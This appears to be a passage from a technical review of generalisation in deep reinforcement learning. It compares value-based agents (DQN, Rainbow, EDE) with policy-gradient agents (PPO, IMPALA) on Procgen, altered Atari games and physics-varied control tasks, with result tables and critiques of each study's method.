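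Another, simpler reason for PPO's low score after training on 100 towers is that it had learned very little it could use elsewhere, since it cleared only one floor of the fixed tower. Both agents ran with default Atari settings that were not tuned for this game. Rainbow's lead therefore mainly reflects how much it learned from varied towers within 20 million steps, and doesn't show that it loses less of what it has learned on unseen towers. Human players cleared 15.6 floors of unseen towers.

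### How Procgen works

In 2019, Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues introduced Procgen in *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning*, and it became the standard test. They thought Sonic had too few levels to measure progress, and they wanted a variety of games, whereas Obstacle Tower was a single game. Procgen has 16 games. In coinrun, for example, the agent jumps between platforms to reach a coin, and in bigfish it eats smaller fish and avoids larger ones.

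In every game, the agent sees a 64 by 64 pixel image and chooses among the same 15 actions. A seed determines each level's layout and graphics, and where and when enemies and objects appear. Within a level, an action taken in a given state always has the same result. The generator doesn't guarantee that every level is solvable, but more than 99% should be.

Procgen has an easy mode and a hard mode. The test described earlier uses easy mode, with 25 million steps on 200 levels. The usual test in hard mode allows 200 million steps on 500 levels. One PPO run takes about 24 hours on a GPU in hard mode and about 3 hours in easy mode, so researchers with modest budgets tend to use easy mode.

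Cobbe and colleagues trained PPO in hard mode on sets of 100 to 100,000 levels. With small sets it overfitted strongly in almost every game, and it needed as many as 10,000 levels to close the generalisation gap. In many games the training return also rose once the set was large enough. The researchers attributed this to the levels acting as a curriculum, in which skills from one level help with another.

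The standard test uses 500 levels because PPO begins to generalise at about that number. Kopping (2022) points out in *Performance Comparison of Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms for the ProGen Benchmark* that other algorithms might need more or fewer levels. The test therefore compares PPO and DQN at a number of levels that suits the study of PPO, and DQN's generalisation gap might close with fewer levels or more.

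Cobbe and colleagues found that PPO almost completely failed to learn when it used the small image network from the 2015 version of DQN. Wider versions of the IMPALA network improved the speed of learning and the return on unseen levels.

### PPO and Rainbow with unlimited levels

Cobbe and colleagues also compared PPO with Rainbow, and people often cite the result as evidence that value-based methods generalise badly. Both agents used the IMPALA network. With its default settings, Rainbow struggled to learn anything beyond trivial behaviour. The researchers suspected that the variety of levels made its gradients too noisy, so they ran eight copies of the learner in parallel and averaged their gradients, which helped greatly. They also enlarged the batches and tuned the learning rate.

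PPO was much more consistent across the 16 games after these changes, but Rainbow did significantly better in several. Rainbow's very low scores in some others came from an instability that the researchers couldn't diagnose.

Both agents trained and were tested on the full range of levels in this experiment, so almost every episode brought a new level and neither agent could gain by memorising. The experiment measured sample efficiency, meaning how quickly each agent learned to play levels in general. An agent that did well had learned something that worked on levels it hadn't seen, so the result has some bearing on generalisation. But it gives no generalisation gap, and it can't show which agent would have overfitted more if trained on only 200 or 500 levels.

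The ranking is nearly the reverse of the one on Obstacle Tower from the same year. If either family had a general advantage, it should have appeared in both studies. Both compared PPO with Rainbow on generated levels, but they used different games, settings and training lengths, and neither isolated the reason for its result.

### Plain DQN and its Atari improvements

Rainbow's poor results suggested that its six additions to DQN might suit Atari better than generated games. In *A Study of Off-Policy Learning in Environments with Procedural Content Generation*, Ehrenberg, Kirk and colleagues (2022) trained DQN on Procgen with and without various additions. Some popular techniques that had improved DQN on Atari did not improve it on Procgen. They concluded that part of the research on DQN had overfitted to tasks with too little diversity.

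According to Jiang and colleagues, the study found that prioritised replay, the Rainbow addition that replays steps with large errors more often, was ineffective on Procgen. It also identified QR-DQN as the best value-based method at that point. Jiang and colleagues adapted their settings from this work, keeping Rainbow's three-step targets but leaving out prioritised replay and the separate estimates of state values and advantages.

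An experiment with PPO suggests why methods chosen on Atari can do poorly on new levels. Cobbe and colleagues imitated Atari by making agents play the same sequence of Procgen levels in every episode, moving to the next level only after completing the last. The agents became competent at the first several levels of most games, but when the researchers put the levels in random order, the agents had learned almost nothing about the game in general. PPO may therefore be as prone to this problem as DQN. A technique that speeds up learning of a fixed sequence would improve results on Atari but do little for new levels.

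In a master's thesis at Saarland University, Kopping compared PPO, two implementations of plain DQN, and REINFORCE. REINFORCE is an older policy-gradient method that updates its policy after each complete episode and has no clipping. All four agents used the IMPALA network. They trained for 3 million steps in easy mode and 12 million in hard mode, with three runs per game.

PPO had the highest training return in every game except plunder, where REINFORCE did about as well. PPO also scored highest on unseen levels. But the abstract lists REINFORCE and one of the DQN agents as the best at generalising, because the thesis measures generalisation only by the gap between returns on training and unseen levels. Those agents had small gaps mostly because they had learned so little. In easy mode, one DQN agent matched the return of an agent trained without seeing the screen in only one game, and the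 other did so in three.

REINFORCE is a policy-gradient method like PPO, yet its training return never rose above the blind agent's in any game. This makes it harder to interpret the thesis's results as a contest between policy-gradient and value-based methods, since directly adjusting action probabilities does not by itself explain PPO's lead.

The settings probably put DQN at a disadvantage too. PPO used values that Procgen's creators had tuned for it, and it normalised its rewards. Kopping tuned DQN on four games, one setting at a time, and left its rewards unscaled. Its learning rate was a fiftieth of the one Jiang and colleagues later used for their value-based agent, and its replay buffer held 50,000 steps, compared with a million in theirs. The training budget in easy mode was only 12% of the standard one. The two DQN implementations behaved differently even though they shared all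 their settings. On caveflyer, climber and coinrun, one improved during training while the other got worse. The comparison is good evidence that PPO is easier to get working on Procgen in a short time, but weak evidence about how well a competently trained DQN agent would generalise.

### EDE against PPO

EDE, the value-based agent that extends QR-DQN, gives a stronger test. Jiang and colleagues trained it under the standard easy protocol, with five runs per game. On the full range of levels, it reached nearly three times QR-DQN's median score and more than twice its interquartile mean. The table below compares EDE's returns with PPO's. The last column gives the blind agent's return, which is the zero point of Procgen's min–max scale.

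| Game | PPO, training | EDE, training | PPO, test | EDE, test | Blind agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| bigfish | 9.2 | 27.5 | 3.7 | 22.1 | 1.0 |
| starpilot | 29.0 | 46.9 | 24.9 | 49.6 | 2.5 |
| bossfight | 8.0 | 10.6 | 7.4 | 10.0 | 0.5 |
| caveflyer | 6.7 | 10.6 | 5.1 | 7.9 | 3.5 |
| dodgeball | 5.3 | 15.9 | 1.6 | 13.3 | 1.5 |
| leaper | 5.5 | 9.0 | 4.9 | 6.4 | 3.0 |
| ninja | 7.3 | 9.1 | 5.9 | 6.1 | 3.5 |
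| climber | 6.9 | 10.0 | 5.6 | 5.7 | 2.0 |
| jumper | 8.3 | 9.0 | 5.9 | 5.7 | 3.0 |
| plunder | 6.1 | 8.2 | 5.2 | 4.9 | 4.5 |
| fruitbot | 28.8 | 27.7 | 26.2 | 25.7 | −1.5 |
| coinrun | 9.4 | 6.6 | 8.6 | 6.7 | 5.0 |
| chaser | 4.1 | 2.2 | 3.5 | 1.6 | 0.5 |
| maze | 9.1 | 5.7 | 5.5 | 3.4 | 5.0 |
| heist | 7.1 | 7.2 | 2.5 | 1.5 | 3.5 |
| miner | 11.7 | 1.1 | 8.4 | 0.7 | 1.5 |

EDE has the higher mean test return in eight games and PPO in the other eight. A difference is treated here as clear if it exceeds the sum of the two agents' standard deviations. By that standard, EDE is ahead in the first five games of the table, PPO is ahead in the last five, and neither is clearly ahead in the middle six.

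EDE has a higher average than PPO, but the size of the gap depends on which average is used. On the min–max scale, the test returns in the table have a mean of 0.34 for EDE and 0.31 for PPO. Without dodgeball, PPO is slightly ahead, with 0.33 to EDE's 0.32. The mean over the middle eight games, which approximates the interquartile mean, is about 0.39 for EDE and 0.29 for PPO. Since QR-DQN scored less than half as much as EDE on the interquartile mean, it must have been well behind PPO. The common belief about PPO was therefore right on this benchmark for value-based methods before EDE.

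EDE's largest leads over PPO are in bigfish, with 22.1 against 3.7, and dodgeball, with 13.3 against 1.6. The bigfish result is weaker evidence because Jiang and colleagues tuned EDE on that game alone. In dodgeball, PPO scored 5.3 on the training levels but almost the same as the blind agent on new ones, while EDE kept most of its return. No improved version of PPO in the same comparison scored above 4.2 on the new dodgeball levels. The dodgeball result therefore shows that value-based learning can generalise well.

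PPO's clear leads have different causes. In chaser, maze and miner, EDE's test returns were low mainly because it learned the training levels poorly. In chaser, where the agent collects objects in a maze while avoiding enemies, EDE's training return was 2.2, about half of PPO's. In maze, its training return of 5.7 was barely above the blind agent's. It also failed to learn the training levels of miner, as described earlier. Jiang and colleagues note that chaser, maze, heist and miner all require planning over long stretches, which still seems difficult for value-based agents.

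The best evidence for PPO in the table is heist, where the two agents had matching training returns but PPO's return fell less than EDE's on new levels. Both agents still did poorly on those levels, with returns below those of the blind agent and random play. Training returns were also close on fruitbot, at 28.8 and 27.7, and there both agents play well on new levels, with almost the same test returns.

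In five games from the middle of the table (leaper, ninja, climber, jumper and plunder), EDE had a higher training return than PPO but lost most or all of that advantage on new levels. In climber, for instance, EDE led by 10.0 to 6.9 in training but only by 5.7 to 5.6 in the test. EDE may have memorised more in these games, or it may have been further along in training, since an agent can keep improving on the 200 training levels after it stops improving on new ones. Test returns for earlier copies of EDE, taken when its training return matched PPO's, would distinguish the two explanations.

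The same loss did not occur in starpilot or bossfight. EDE's test return in starpilot was slightly higher than its training return, and in bossfight both agents had a gap of 0.6 between training and test returns. Whether EDE or PPO keeps more of its training return on unseen levels therefore depends on the game, at least at the end of training.

The PPO figures come from an earlier paper, and the two agents chose actions by different rules in the test, so these differences in procedure could partly explain gaps of one or two points. The gaps in bigfish and dodgeball are probably too large to be explained this way.

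Plain PPO is also no longer the strongest policy-gradient agent on Procgen. IDAAC, which builds on PPO but trains the policy and value function separately, has a higher test return than EDE in 11 of the 16 games. In plunder, IDAAC scored 23.3, PPO 5.2 and EDE 4.9, so the two policy-gradient methods differed far more than PPO and EDE did. Comparing plain PPO with an improved value-based agent is therefore biased towards value-based methods. Comparing it with plain DQN has the opposite bias.

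### Crafter

Jiang and colleagues also tested EDE on Crafter, the survival game with unlimited worlds. Each agent trained for a million steps and received a score summarising how many of the game's abilities it mastered. Over ten runs, Rainbow scored 4.3%, PPO 4.6% and EDE 11.7%. DreamerV2, an agent that learns a model of its environment, scored 10.0%.

Rainbow and PPO score almost the same on Crafter, so the usual gap between value-based and policy-gradient agents is absent even without EDE. EDE, which is also value-based, scores more than twice as high as plain PPO when every episode is new. But Crafter has no held-out worlds, so it measures how quickly an agent learns across many worlds, as does the experiment with PPO and Rainbow on unlimited Procgen levels.

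The gain over Rainbow may not come entirely from exploration. Jiang and colleagues describe their exploration method as the only change to a Rainbow agent, but according to their list of settings, they also replaced C51 with QR-DQN, doubled the batch size and removed prioritised replay. Prioritised replay has been found not to help on Procgen, so removing it could have contributed to the improvement.

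### Agents since EDE

Value-based agents have continued to improve. *Beyond The Rainbow* (2024) introduced BTR, an extended version of Rainbow meant to run on a desktop computer. On Procgen, BTR beat Rainbow with a wide IMPALA network after 200 million frames, and took 8 hours rather than 41. Its developers did not design it for generated environments and say that it doesn't compete with the best methods on Procgen. Since the comparison is with Rainbow, it doesn't show whether BTR would beat PPO on levels outside a limited training set.

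The stabilised form of Q-learning from 2026, which reportedly outperformed PPO, is more directly relevant. Like EDE, it suggests that a carefully built value-based agent can now match or exceed plain PPO on average, though neither result shows that plain DQN can.

*Impoola* (2025) comes closer to a controlled comparison, although its subject is network design. It replaces the usual IMPALA network with one that uses average pooling, trains both PPO and DQN with the new network at the same width, and plots their returns on the training and test levels of Procgen's easy mode. Using the same network removes one of the main obstacles to a fair comparison, but the two agents still follow different action rules. Testing both agents under each rule would test the claim more cleanly.

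### New levels from a known generator

All the Procgen comparisons test agents on new levels from the same generator that made their training levels. In coinrun, the platforms are in new places, but the agent still jumps in the same way, the coin is still the goal, and the graphics come from the same collection. A high Procgen score therefore gives little reason to expect an agent to succeed when the rules, the physics or the goal change.

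On unseen towers in Obstacle Tower, Rainbow scored 3.4 floors and PPO scored 0.8. When the unseen towers also had a visual theme that was absent from training, Rainbow scored 0.8 and PPO scored 0.6. The change of appearance removed nearly all of Rainbow's advantage, although the rules of the game were the same and an agent that recognised doors under any texture could have kept climbing.

Most of the comparisons also use a single number of training levels, so they can't show whether the ranking would hold with more or fewer. A developer who can easily generate levels would want results for 2,000 training levels, while someone with only a few real environments would care more about results for 20.

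In coinrun, where the reward is 10 for completing a level and 0 otherwise, EDE completed about two thirds of its attempts on test levels and PPO completed 86%. These averages don't show whether the failures were random or concentrated in certain layouts. An agent that always fails at wide gaps can have a good average if wide gaps are rare, but its score will drop sharply in a variant with many of them. Researchers could look for such weaknesses by grouping the test levels by feature and reporting each agent's success rate on each group.

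An experimenter could make a somewhat harder test from Procgen's existing games by training DQN and PPO in easy mode and testing them in hard mode, where levels tend to be larger or have more enemies. The rules and physics would stay the same, but many of the test levels would be rare or absent in training, and the two algorithms might rank differently than they do in easy mode.

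## Tests on altered versions of familiar Atari games

When an agent fails on a new Procgen level, it's hard to tell why, because the layout, graphics and enemies have all changed at once. Atari games allow a narrower test. Researchers train an agent on the ordinary game, change one feature, such as the speed of the cars or the position of a shield, and let the agent play again without further training. Some tests use alternative modes that the games' original designers built in, and others use changes the researchers made themselves.

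### DQN on built-in game modes

Many Atari games came with several modes and difficulty settings, which Farebrother, Machado and Bowling (2018) used to test DQN in *Generalization and Regularization in DQN*. They trained the algorithm on the default setting of four games for 50 million frames. Each agent then played 100 episodes in other settings of the same game, and they averaged the results over five training runs. The emulator sometimes repeated an agent's previous action instead of carrying out its new one, so the agent couldn't rely on a memorised sequence of button presses even in the default game.

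In Freeway, the player guides a chicken across a busy road as many times as possible. In Hero, the player searches caves for trapped miners. In Breakout, the player knocks out bricks with a ball, and in Space Invaders, the player shoots rows of aliens. On the default settings, DQN scored 31.4 in Freeway, 9,034 in Hero, 72.5 in Breakout and 699 in Space Invaders. The table shows its scores on the other settings, along with three comparisons.

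| Setting | DQN trained on the default | The same, with regularisation | DQN trained on this setting | Best single action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway, more and faster traffic | 0.2 | 5.8 | 4.8 | 5.0 |
| Freeway, the same, and a collision sends the chicken back to the start | 0.1 | 4.4 | 0.0 | 4.2 |
| Freeway, some cars change speed | 15.8 | 20.6 | 29.9 | 7.5 |
| Hero, starting at level 5 | 82 | 117 | 1,425 | 76 |
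| Hero, starting at a still later level | 34 | 30 | 326 | 12 |
| Breakout, hidden bricks | 43.4 | 31.0 | 67.6 | 1.8 |
| Space Invaders, moving shields | 259 | 456 | 754 | 193 |
| Space Invaders, moving shields and a wider ship | 140 | 146 | 699 | 181 |
| Space Invaders, hidden aliens | 179 | 290 | 518 | 175 |

The fourth column is needed because some settings are harder than the default, so a lower score there doesn't necessarily mean the agent generalised badly. A DQN agent trained with moving shields scored 754, slightly more than DQN scores on the default game. That setting is therefore no harder for DQN to learn, yet the agent trained on the default game scored only 259 there. In Hero, even the agents trained on the later levels scored far lower than agents did on the default setting, so part of the fall from 9,034 to 82 comes from the difficulty of those levels.

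The last column gives a minimal baseline, the score of an agent that presses the same button throughout. DQN scored below this baseline in three of the nine settings. In Freeway with heavier traffic, an agent that had learned to cross the default road almost perfectly scored 0.2, while repeating a single action scored 5.0.

Farebrother and colleagues also tested copies of the Freeway agents saved every 500,000 frames. In both settings with heavier traffic, the score rose and then fell as training on the default game continued. The agents apparently learned something general about crossing roads and later replaced it with behaviour suited to one pattern of traffic. In the setting where some cars change speed, the score levelled off instead. The other games showed no clear rise and fall.

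### Regularisation and fine-tuning

Regularisation discourages a network from fitting its training data too closely. Farebrother and colleagues combined two standard forms of it. Dropout switches off randomly chosen units during training, in this case 5% of those in the convolutional layers and 10% of those in the first fully connected layer, so that the network can't depend on a few of them. ℓ2 regularisation adds a penalty for large weights to DQN's loss:

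(y − Q(s, a; θ))² + (λ/2)‖θ‖²,

where ‖θ‖² is the sum of the squared weights and λ was 0.0001.

With both, DQN's average score rose in seven of the nine settings. In the two Freeway settings with heavier traffic, the regularised agent scored 5.8 and 4.4, close to the 5.0 and 4.2 from repeating a single action, so it may have learned little more than to keep walking. The researchers had also chosen the strength of the regularisation on Freeway, partly based on performance in the altered settings, so Freeway is a poor independent test of it. In Space Invaders, the results varied widely between runs, and the score of 290 with hidden aliens has a standard deviation of 258.

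In Breakout, regularisation lowered the agent's score on the default game from 72.5 to 34.1 and its score with hidden bricks from 43.4 to 31.0. The gap between the two scores shrank from 29.1 to 3.1 only because the default score fell further.

Regularisation helped more when the agents were fine-tuned, meaning that they continued training on the new setting. After another 50 million frames, the regularised agents beat the unregularised ones in all nine settings. They also beat agents trained from scratch for 50 million frames in eight settings, and agents trained from scratch for 100 million frames, the same total as their own, in six. In Freeway with heavier traffic, the regularised agents scored 25.4, compared with 7.5 for agents trained only on that setting for 100 million frames.

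Farebrother and colleagues expected that it would be best to relearn the last layers, which turn features into action values, from scratch. They kept only the early layers of the regularised network, gave the rest random weights and trained again. In most settings this did worse than fine-tuning the whole network. In the same Freeway setting, it scored only 0.7 when they kept just the convolutional layers. The later layers therefore also held useful knowledge, although not enough for the agent to play the new setting well without further training.

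Fine-tuning distinguishes two reasons an agent might fail on a variant, although it isn't a zero-shot test. The agent may have learned nothing relevant to the variant, or it may have learned useful features and still chosen the wrong actions. Many of DQN's failures were partly of the second kind, since later training went better when it started from DQN's trained network than from scratch.

The study is good evidence that DQN can overfit to one version of a game, but it doesn't show that PPO does better, because Farebrother and colleagues didn't train any PPO agents. A PPO agent trained on one unchanging road could also adapt to its traffic pattern.

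### How HackAtari alters a game

Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues (2025) directly compared DQN, PPO and several related agents on 32 variants of 17 Atari games in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*. They made the variants with HackAtari, a tool whose first version, described in *HackAtari* (2024), offered 50 variations on 16 games.

An Atari game stores its changing quantities, such as the position of a paddle or the number of lives, at fixed places in the console's memory. HackAtari runs the original game in an emulator and overwrites some of these values during play. The game's own code then uses the altered values to draw the screen and detect collisions. For example, HackAtari can move an object a few pixels by adding a small amount to its stored position. In Kangaroo, a climbing game, it can stop monkeys from appearing.

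Delfosse and Blüml were mainly interested in changes that make a game easier or leave it about as hard as before. Most of the built-in settings that Farebrother and colleagues used add some difficulty, but a Freeway road without moving cars is simpler than the original. Delfosse and Blüml report that trained agents fail to cross this road, although a person who can cross the original can cross this one too.

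The researchers also tested human players to check that the variants were as easy as they seemed. People coped with the simplified games, unlike the agents. Human players have years of experience with roads, balls and other games, so the contrast is weak evidence about how DQN or PPO learns, but it does rule out the explanation that the agents failed because the variants were harder.

The agents trained for 200 million frames on the unmodified games and did not train on the variants. The scores come from three training runs per agent and 30 episodes per setting.

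### DQN and PPO on the same variants

Atari games use very different scales, and Pong scores can be negative. Delfosse and colleagues therefore measure the change in performance relative to how far the agent was above random play:

performance change = (modified score − original score) / (original score − random score).

A value of 0% means that the agent scores as well as before, and −100% means that its score has fallen to the random score. Positive values mean that its score has improved.

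In one variant of Space Invaders, the shields stand three pixels away from their usual position. DQN's score fell from 4,173 to 475 and PPO's from 1,406 to 1,158. A random policy scores about 148 in this game, according to the reference values that Atari researchers customarily use. The formula gives

DQN: (475 − 4,173) / (4,173 − 148) = −3,698 / 4,025, or −92%

PPO: (1,158 − 1,406) / (1,406 − 148) = −248 / 1,258, or −20%.

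The exact random score hardly matters here, since any value between 100 and 200 gives a loss of 91–93% for DQN and 19–21% for PPO. But subtracting the random score is essential in Pong. DQN's score fell from 19 to −15, and dividing that change by 19 would give a loss of 179%, which has no clear meaning. Subtracting the customary random score of −20.7 from the original 19 before dividing gives a loss of 86%.

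Here are the same calculations for three variants, with 664 as the random score in Star Gunner, a shooting game.

| Variant | DQN, original | DQN, modified | DQN, change | PPO, original | PPO, modified | PPO, change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Space Invaders, shifted shields | 4,173 | 475 | −92% | 1,406 | 1,158 | −20% |
| Pong, lazy opponent | 19 | −15 | −86% | 18 | −15 | −85% |
| Star Gunner, static flyers | 59,269 | 235,031 | +300% | 29,288 | 4,244 | −87% |

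PPO coped far better than DQN with the altered version of Space Invaders, DQN coped far better in Star Gunner, and the two failed almost equally in Pong. Which algorithm appears to generalise better, if either, therefore depends on the game tested.

An agent with a low original score has less to lose, so comparing drops in score also requires comparing the original scores. In Space Invaders, DQN's original score was about three times PPO's. A high score may depend on precise habits, such as shooting from a particular spot beside a shield, which a small shift could disrupt without affecting cruder play. If so, PPO's smaller loss might reflect weaker play on the original game rather than a better way of learning. But PPO also scored higher after the change, by 1,158 to 475, so it was the better choice for the shifted game whatever the reason for its smaller loss.

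DQN's weakness in this game fits the earlier results. Farebrother and colleagues' agents, which had much less training, also lost most of their score when the shields moved. Neither experiment shows how the network used the shields. Comparing agents with equal scores on the original game would help here too.

The Star Gunner result also needs careful interpretation, because flyers that stay still are easier to hit and DQN's score could have quadrupled without any adaptation. The score of an agent trained on static flyers would be a useful comparison. If that score were a million, DQN's 235,031 would look much less impressive. PPO's fall is easier to interpret, since it lost most of its score on a game that had become simpler.

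A gain of 300% can also dominate an average, as dodgeball could on Procgen, because it offsets three complete drops to the random score.

### Shortcut learning in Pong

Pong is the study's clearest example of shortcut learning, in which an agent relies on a cue that happens to work during training instead of the one that matters for the task. In the ordinary game, the opponent's paddle follows the ball up and down, so its height is a good guide to where the ball is. An agent that positions its paddle partly by watching its opponent can return the ball almost as reliably as one that watches the ball itself.

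Both of these agents win in training, so the training return can't distinguish between them, but the lazy-opponent variant can. In this variant, the opponent's paddle stops moving for part of the rally, so its position no longer matches the ball's. This should make the game easier, since the opponent is slower to reach the next shot. A game of Pong ends when one side reaches 21 points, and the score is the difference between the two sides' points. DQN's score fell from 19 to −15, which corresponds to going from a win of about 21–2 to a loss of about 6–21. PPO went from a win of about 21–3 to the same loss.

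Neither learning rule favours the ball over the paddle as a cue. If both cues predict the reward equally well in training, DQN and PPO can each learn to rely on either cue or a mixture of the two. Training against a wider range of opponents would break the correlation between paddle and ball for both algorithms.

The agents may have scored low because they had relied on following the opponent, or because the frozen paddle was unfamiliar and confused the network in some other way. A researcher could distinguish these explanations by taking single frames, moving only the opponent's paddle, and checking whether the agent's chosen move shifts in the same direction. This experiment would also measure how strongly DQN and PPO each depend on the opponent's paddle position, which the final scores can't show once both have collapsed.

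Researchers often inspect trained agents with saliency maps, which mark the parts of the picture that most influence the network's output. According to Delfosse and colleagues, these maps looked sensible for the Pong agent in the original game and did not reveal the shortcut. A map can highlight both the ball and the opponent, which may not seem odd to a person looking at it.

Beylier, Selder and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, tried to make this kind of inspection more reliable. They added up the saliency of each object's pixels, such as those of the ball or a paddle, over a fixed set of 50 images, and repeated the measurement throughout training. They compared A2C, PPO, DQN and QR-DQN on four Atari games and found that the algorithms distribute their attention differently.

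Beylier and colleagues also caution that attention to an object doesn't prove that the policy uses it, so they paired the attention maps with behavioural tests. These included changes to the colours of Breakout's bricks and to the score display and wall above them. A difference in attention between PPO and DQN can suggest where to look for shortcuts, but tests on an altered game are still needed to show whether the difference affects play.

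### Algorithm or architecture

The three variants above were chosen because they differ so much. Delfosse and colleagues also report average losses over the simplified games on a human-normalised scale, where 0 is random play and 1 is human play. DQN lost 1.3 and PPO lost 1.2, a small difference for three training runs. Among the other value-based agents, C51 lost 1.4, and so did M-DQN, a version of DQN that adds a bonus for actions its current policy already favours. i-DQN, which learns several successive value updates at once, lost 1.0.

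IMPALA, the distributed actor-critic method, lost only 0.5. The largest difference was therefore between two policy-gradient methods, IMPALA and PPO, rather than between a policy-gradient method and a value-based one. Delfosse and colleagues concluded that network architecture mattered more than the learning algorithm.

The human-normalised scale makes the problem of low starting scores worse, because losses aren't divided by the agent's original score. In Space Invaders, where the human score normally used is about 1,669, DQN started at 2.6 and PPO at 0.8. PPO would have lost only 0.8 if it had fallen to random play, whereas DQN lost 2.4. An agent with modest scores on the original games can therefore show a small average loss without being robust, so IMPALA's average loss of 0.5 is hard to interpret without its original scores.

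There is also some doubt about which networks the agents used. The main text of the study gives PPO the standard Atari network, while an appendix describes an encoder like IMPALA's. An encoder is the part of the network that turns the picture into features. The two descriptions lead to different readings of the results:

- If PPO had the standard network, the comparison with DQN is fairly clean in this respect. But then PPO and IMPALA differed in both algorithm and network, and the results can't show which of the two made IMPALA more robust.
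- If PPO had an IMPALA-style encoder, it shared its architecture with the agent that did best and still lost more than twice as much. The encoder could then hardly explain IMPALA's advantage, and the comparison with DQN would mix the effect of the algorithm with that of the network.

Neither reading firmly shows that architecture matters more than algorithm. Agents given a simplified picture provide better evidence that something other than the learning rule matters. Delfosse and colleagues tested agents that see masks marking the objects on the screen, or work from the objects' properties. These agents lost between 0.2 and 0.7, less than DQN or PPO. SCoBots, which base their decisions on relations between objects, lost the least. Removing irrelevant pixels leaves fewer cues to misuse, though an agent can still follow the wrong object, as in Pong. The reservation about original scores also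 applies here.

Another difficulty is that the DQN and PPO agents may differ in their code, tuning and treatment of the screen or rewards, because the researchers downloaded most of them instead of training them. Downloading them saved a great deal of computing time and means that the agents represent what other people use. Delfosse and Blüml list the study as a preprint, which they presented at a workshop of the Reinforcement Learning Conference and at the European Workshop on Reinforcement Learning in 2025.

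The length of training could also matter. A single test after 200 million frames can't show whether DQN and PPO would rank the same way earlier in training. Farebrother and colleagues trained their Freeway agents for only a quarter as long, and the agents did worse on some variants as training on the default game continued.

### Rebuilt games and new variants in 2026

HackAtari edits a game's memory, so it can't move objects whose positions aren't stored there, such as the ladders in Kangaroo. Delfosse, Emunds and colleagues (2026), in *JAXtari*, avoided this limit by rewriting more than 45 Atari games from scratch. In their versions, a researcher can move the ladders, change the rewards or turn a bonus into a penalty with a few lines of code. The games run on a graphics processor, where a PPO agent that learns from the screen can complete 100 million steps in under an hour.

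Delfosse and colleagues trained PPO on the unmodified versions of 15 games, generally for 10 million steps with three runs each, and tested it zero-shot on many modifications. Scores mostly fell and rarely improved. Besides the ordinary performance change, they report its absolute size, so that a large gain on one variant doesn't cancel out a large loss on another. A large change in either direction, such as Star Gunner's, therefore counts as a sign of sensitivity.

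The rebuilt games differ slightly from the originals. PPO learns both at a similar pace and finds some of the same shortcuts, including one in Kangaroo, but an agent trained in one version doesn't transfer directly to the other. Small differences in timing or random numbers are enough to disrupt its play. The rebuilt games are therefore accidental variants themselves, though a human player might not notice the differences.

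The experiments confirm that PPO is fragile, using a wider set of changes than earlier tests did. They included no DQN agents and the 2018 study included no PPO agents, so neither study compares the two algorithms.

In *PlayTrain* (2026), a language model creates variants by writing small games and then altering them. Some variants change quantities such as gravity or character speed, and others change only the appearance. PPO and IMPALA used the same encoder, so the doubt about networks in the HackAtari results doesn't apply here. But the agents trained on the variants themselves, so their scores measure how well they learned each version, not how well they coped with an unseen one.

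JAXtari would make a stronger comparison of DQN and PPO practical, since it also supplies the screen images both algorithms need. Besides applying the usual controls, a researcher could train an agent from scratch on each variant to find out what score is possible.

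## Tests with changed physics and in applied simulators

A change in physics, such as a worn motor in a robot, may not show in what the agent observes, unlike most changes to an Atari game. Researchers have tested agents on such changes in simulated control tasks, and on new road layouts and traffic in driving simulators. These tests are closer to practical use than video games, but those that compare DQN and PPO directly are small.

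### Inside and outside the training range

Packer, Gao and colleagues (2018), in *Assessing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish interpolation, success with physical parameters similar to those in training, from extrapolation, success with parameters outside the training range. They made three versions of each of six control tasks. In one task, where the agent has to keep a pendulum upright, the fixed version always has a length and a mass of 1. The random version draws both afresh for every episode from between 0.75 and 1.25. The extreme version draws each from either 0.5 to 0.75 or 1.25 to 1.5.

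The interpolation score is the success rate of agents trained and tested on the random version. The extrapolation score is the geometric mean of three success rates, named by training version and then test version: fixed to random, fixed to extreme, and random to extreme. A zero in any one of them makes the score zero. The table gives average success rates over the six tasks, in percent, from five runs.

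| Agent | Network | Fixed version | Interpolation | Extrapolation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A2C | Feed-forward | 78 | 77 | 64 |
| PPO | Feed-forward | 78 | 71 | 48 |
| A2C | Recurrent | 81 | 72 | 61 |
| PPO | Recurrent | 27 | 41 | 22 |

Packer and colleagues trained no DQN agents, so their results can't show whether PPO generalises better than DQN. With the feed-forward network, A2C and PPO, both policy-gradient methods, did equally well on the fixed versions, but A2C was 15 points ahead in extrapolation. A recurrent network, which keeps a memory of earlier steps, could in principle adjust to changed physics, but PPO trained poorly with it even on the fixed versions.

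Generalisation also depended heavily on the task. On Hopper, a one-legged robot, PPO's success rate with the feed-forward network was 86% on the fixed version, 40% in interpolation and 10% in extrapolation. On CartPole, both algorithms extrapolated well with that network.

More recent work confirms that PPO can overfit to one set of physical parameters. In *Evolutionary Bilevel Reward Shaping for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), PPO trained on a single fixed environment kept improving there, but its return stayed low on versions with a different mass, friction or gravity.

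### CartPole in three physics engines

Mohammed and Valdenegro-Toro (2020), in *Can Reinforcement Learning for Continuous Control Generalize Across Physics Engines?*, compared DQN and PPO on CartPole. The agent pushes a cart left or right to balance a pole on it and earns one point per step, up to 200. They used three implementations of the task, two built with the general-purpose physics engines PyBullet and ODE and one that uses the hand-coded equations in OpenAI Gym. They trained each algorithm 100 times in each implementation, with a different random seed each time, and tested every agent 100 times in all three. The table gives mean returns and standard deviations across seeds.

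| Trained in | Tested in | DQN | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| PyBullet | PyBullet | 93.3 ± 44.2 | 194.8 ± 12.8 |
| PyBullet | Gym | 10.4 ± 2.5 | 25.5 ± 9.8 |
| PyBullet | ODE | 6.0 ± 2.3 | 13.3 ± 4.5 |
| Gym | Gym | 126.5 ± 67.6 | 193.2 ± 13.6 |
| Gym | PyBullet | 8.9 ± 2.7 | 18.1 ± 8.1 |
| Gym | ODE | 66.9 ± 53.7 | 75.6 ± 37.5 |
| ODE | ODE | 112.3 ± 78.9 | 195.0 ± 9.5 |
| ODE | PyBullet | 11.1 ± 5.7 | 22.5 ± 8.3 |
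| ODE | Gym | 117.4 ± 78.1 | 118.0 ± 66.2 |

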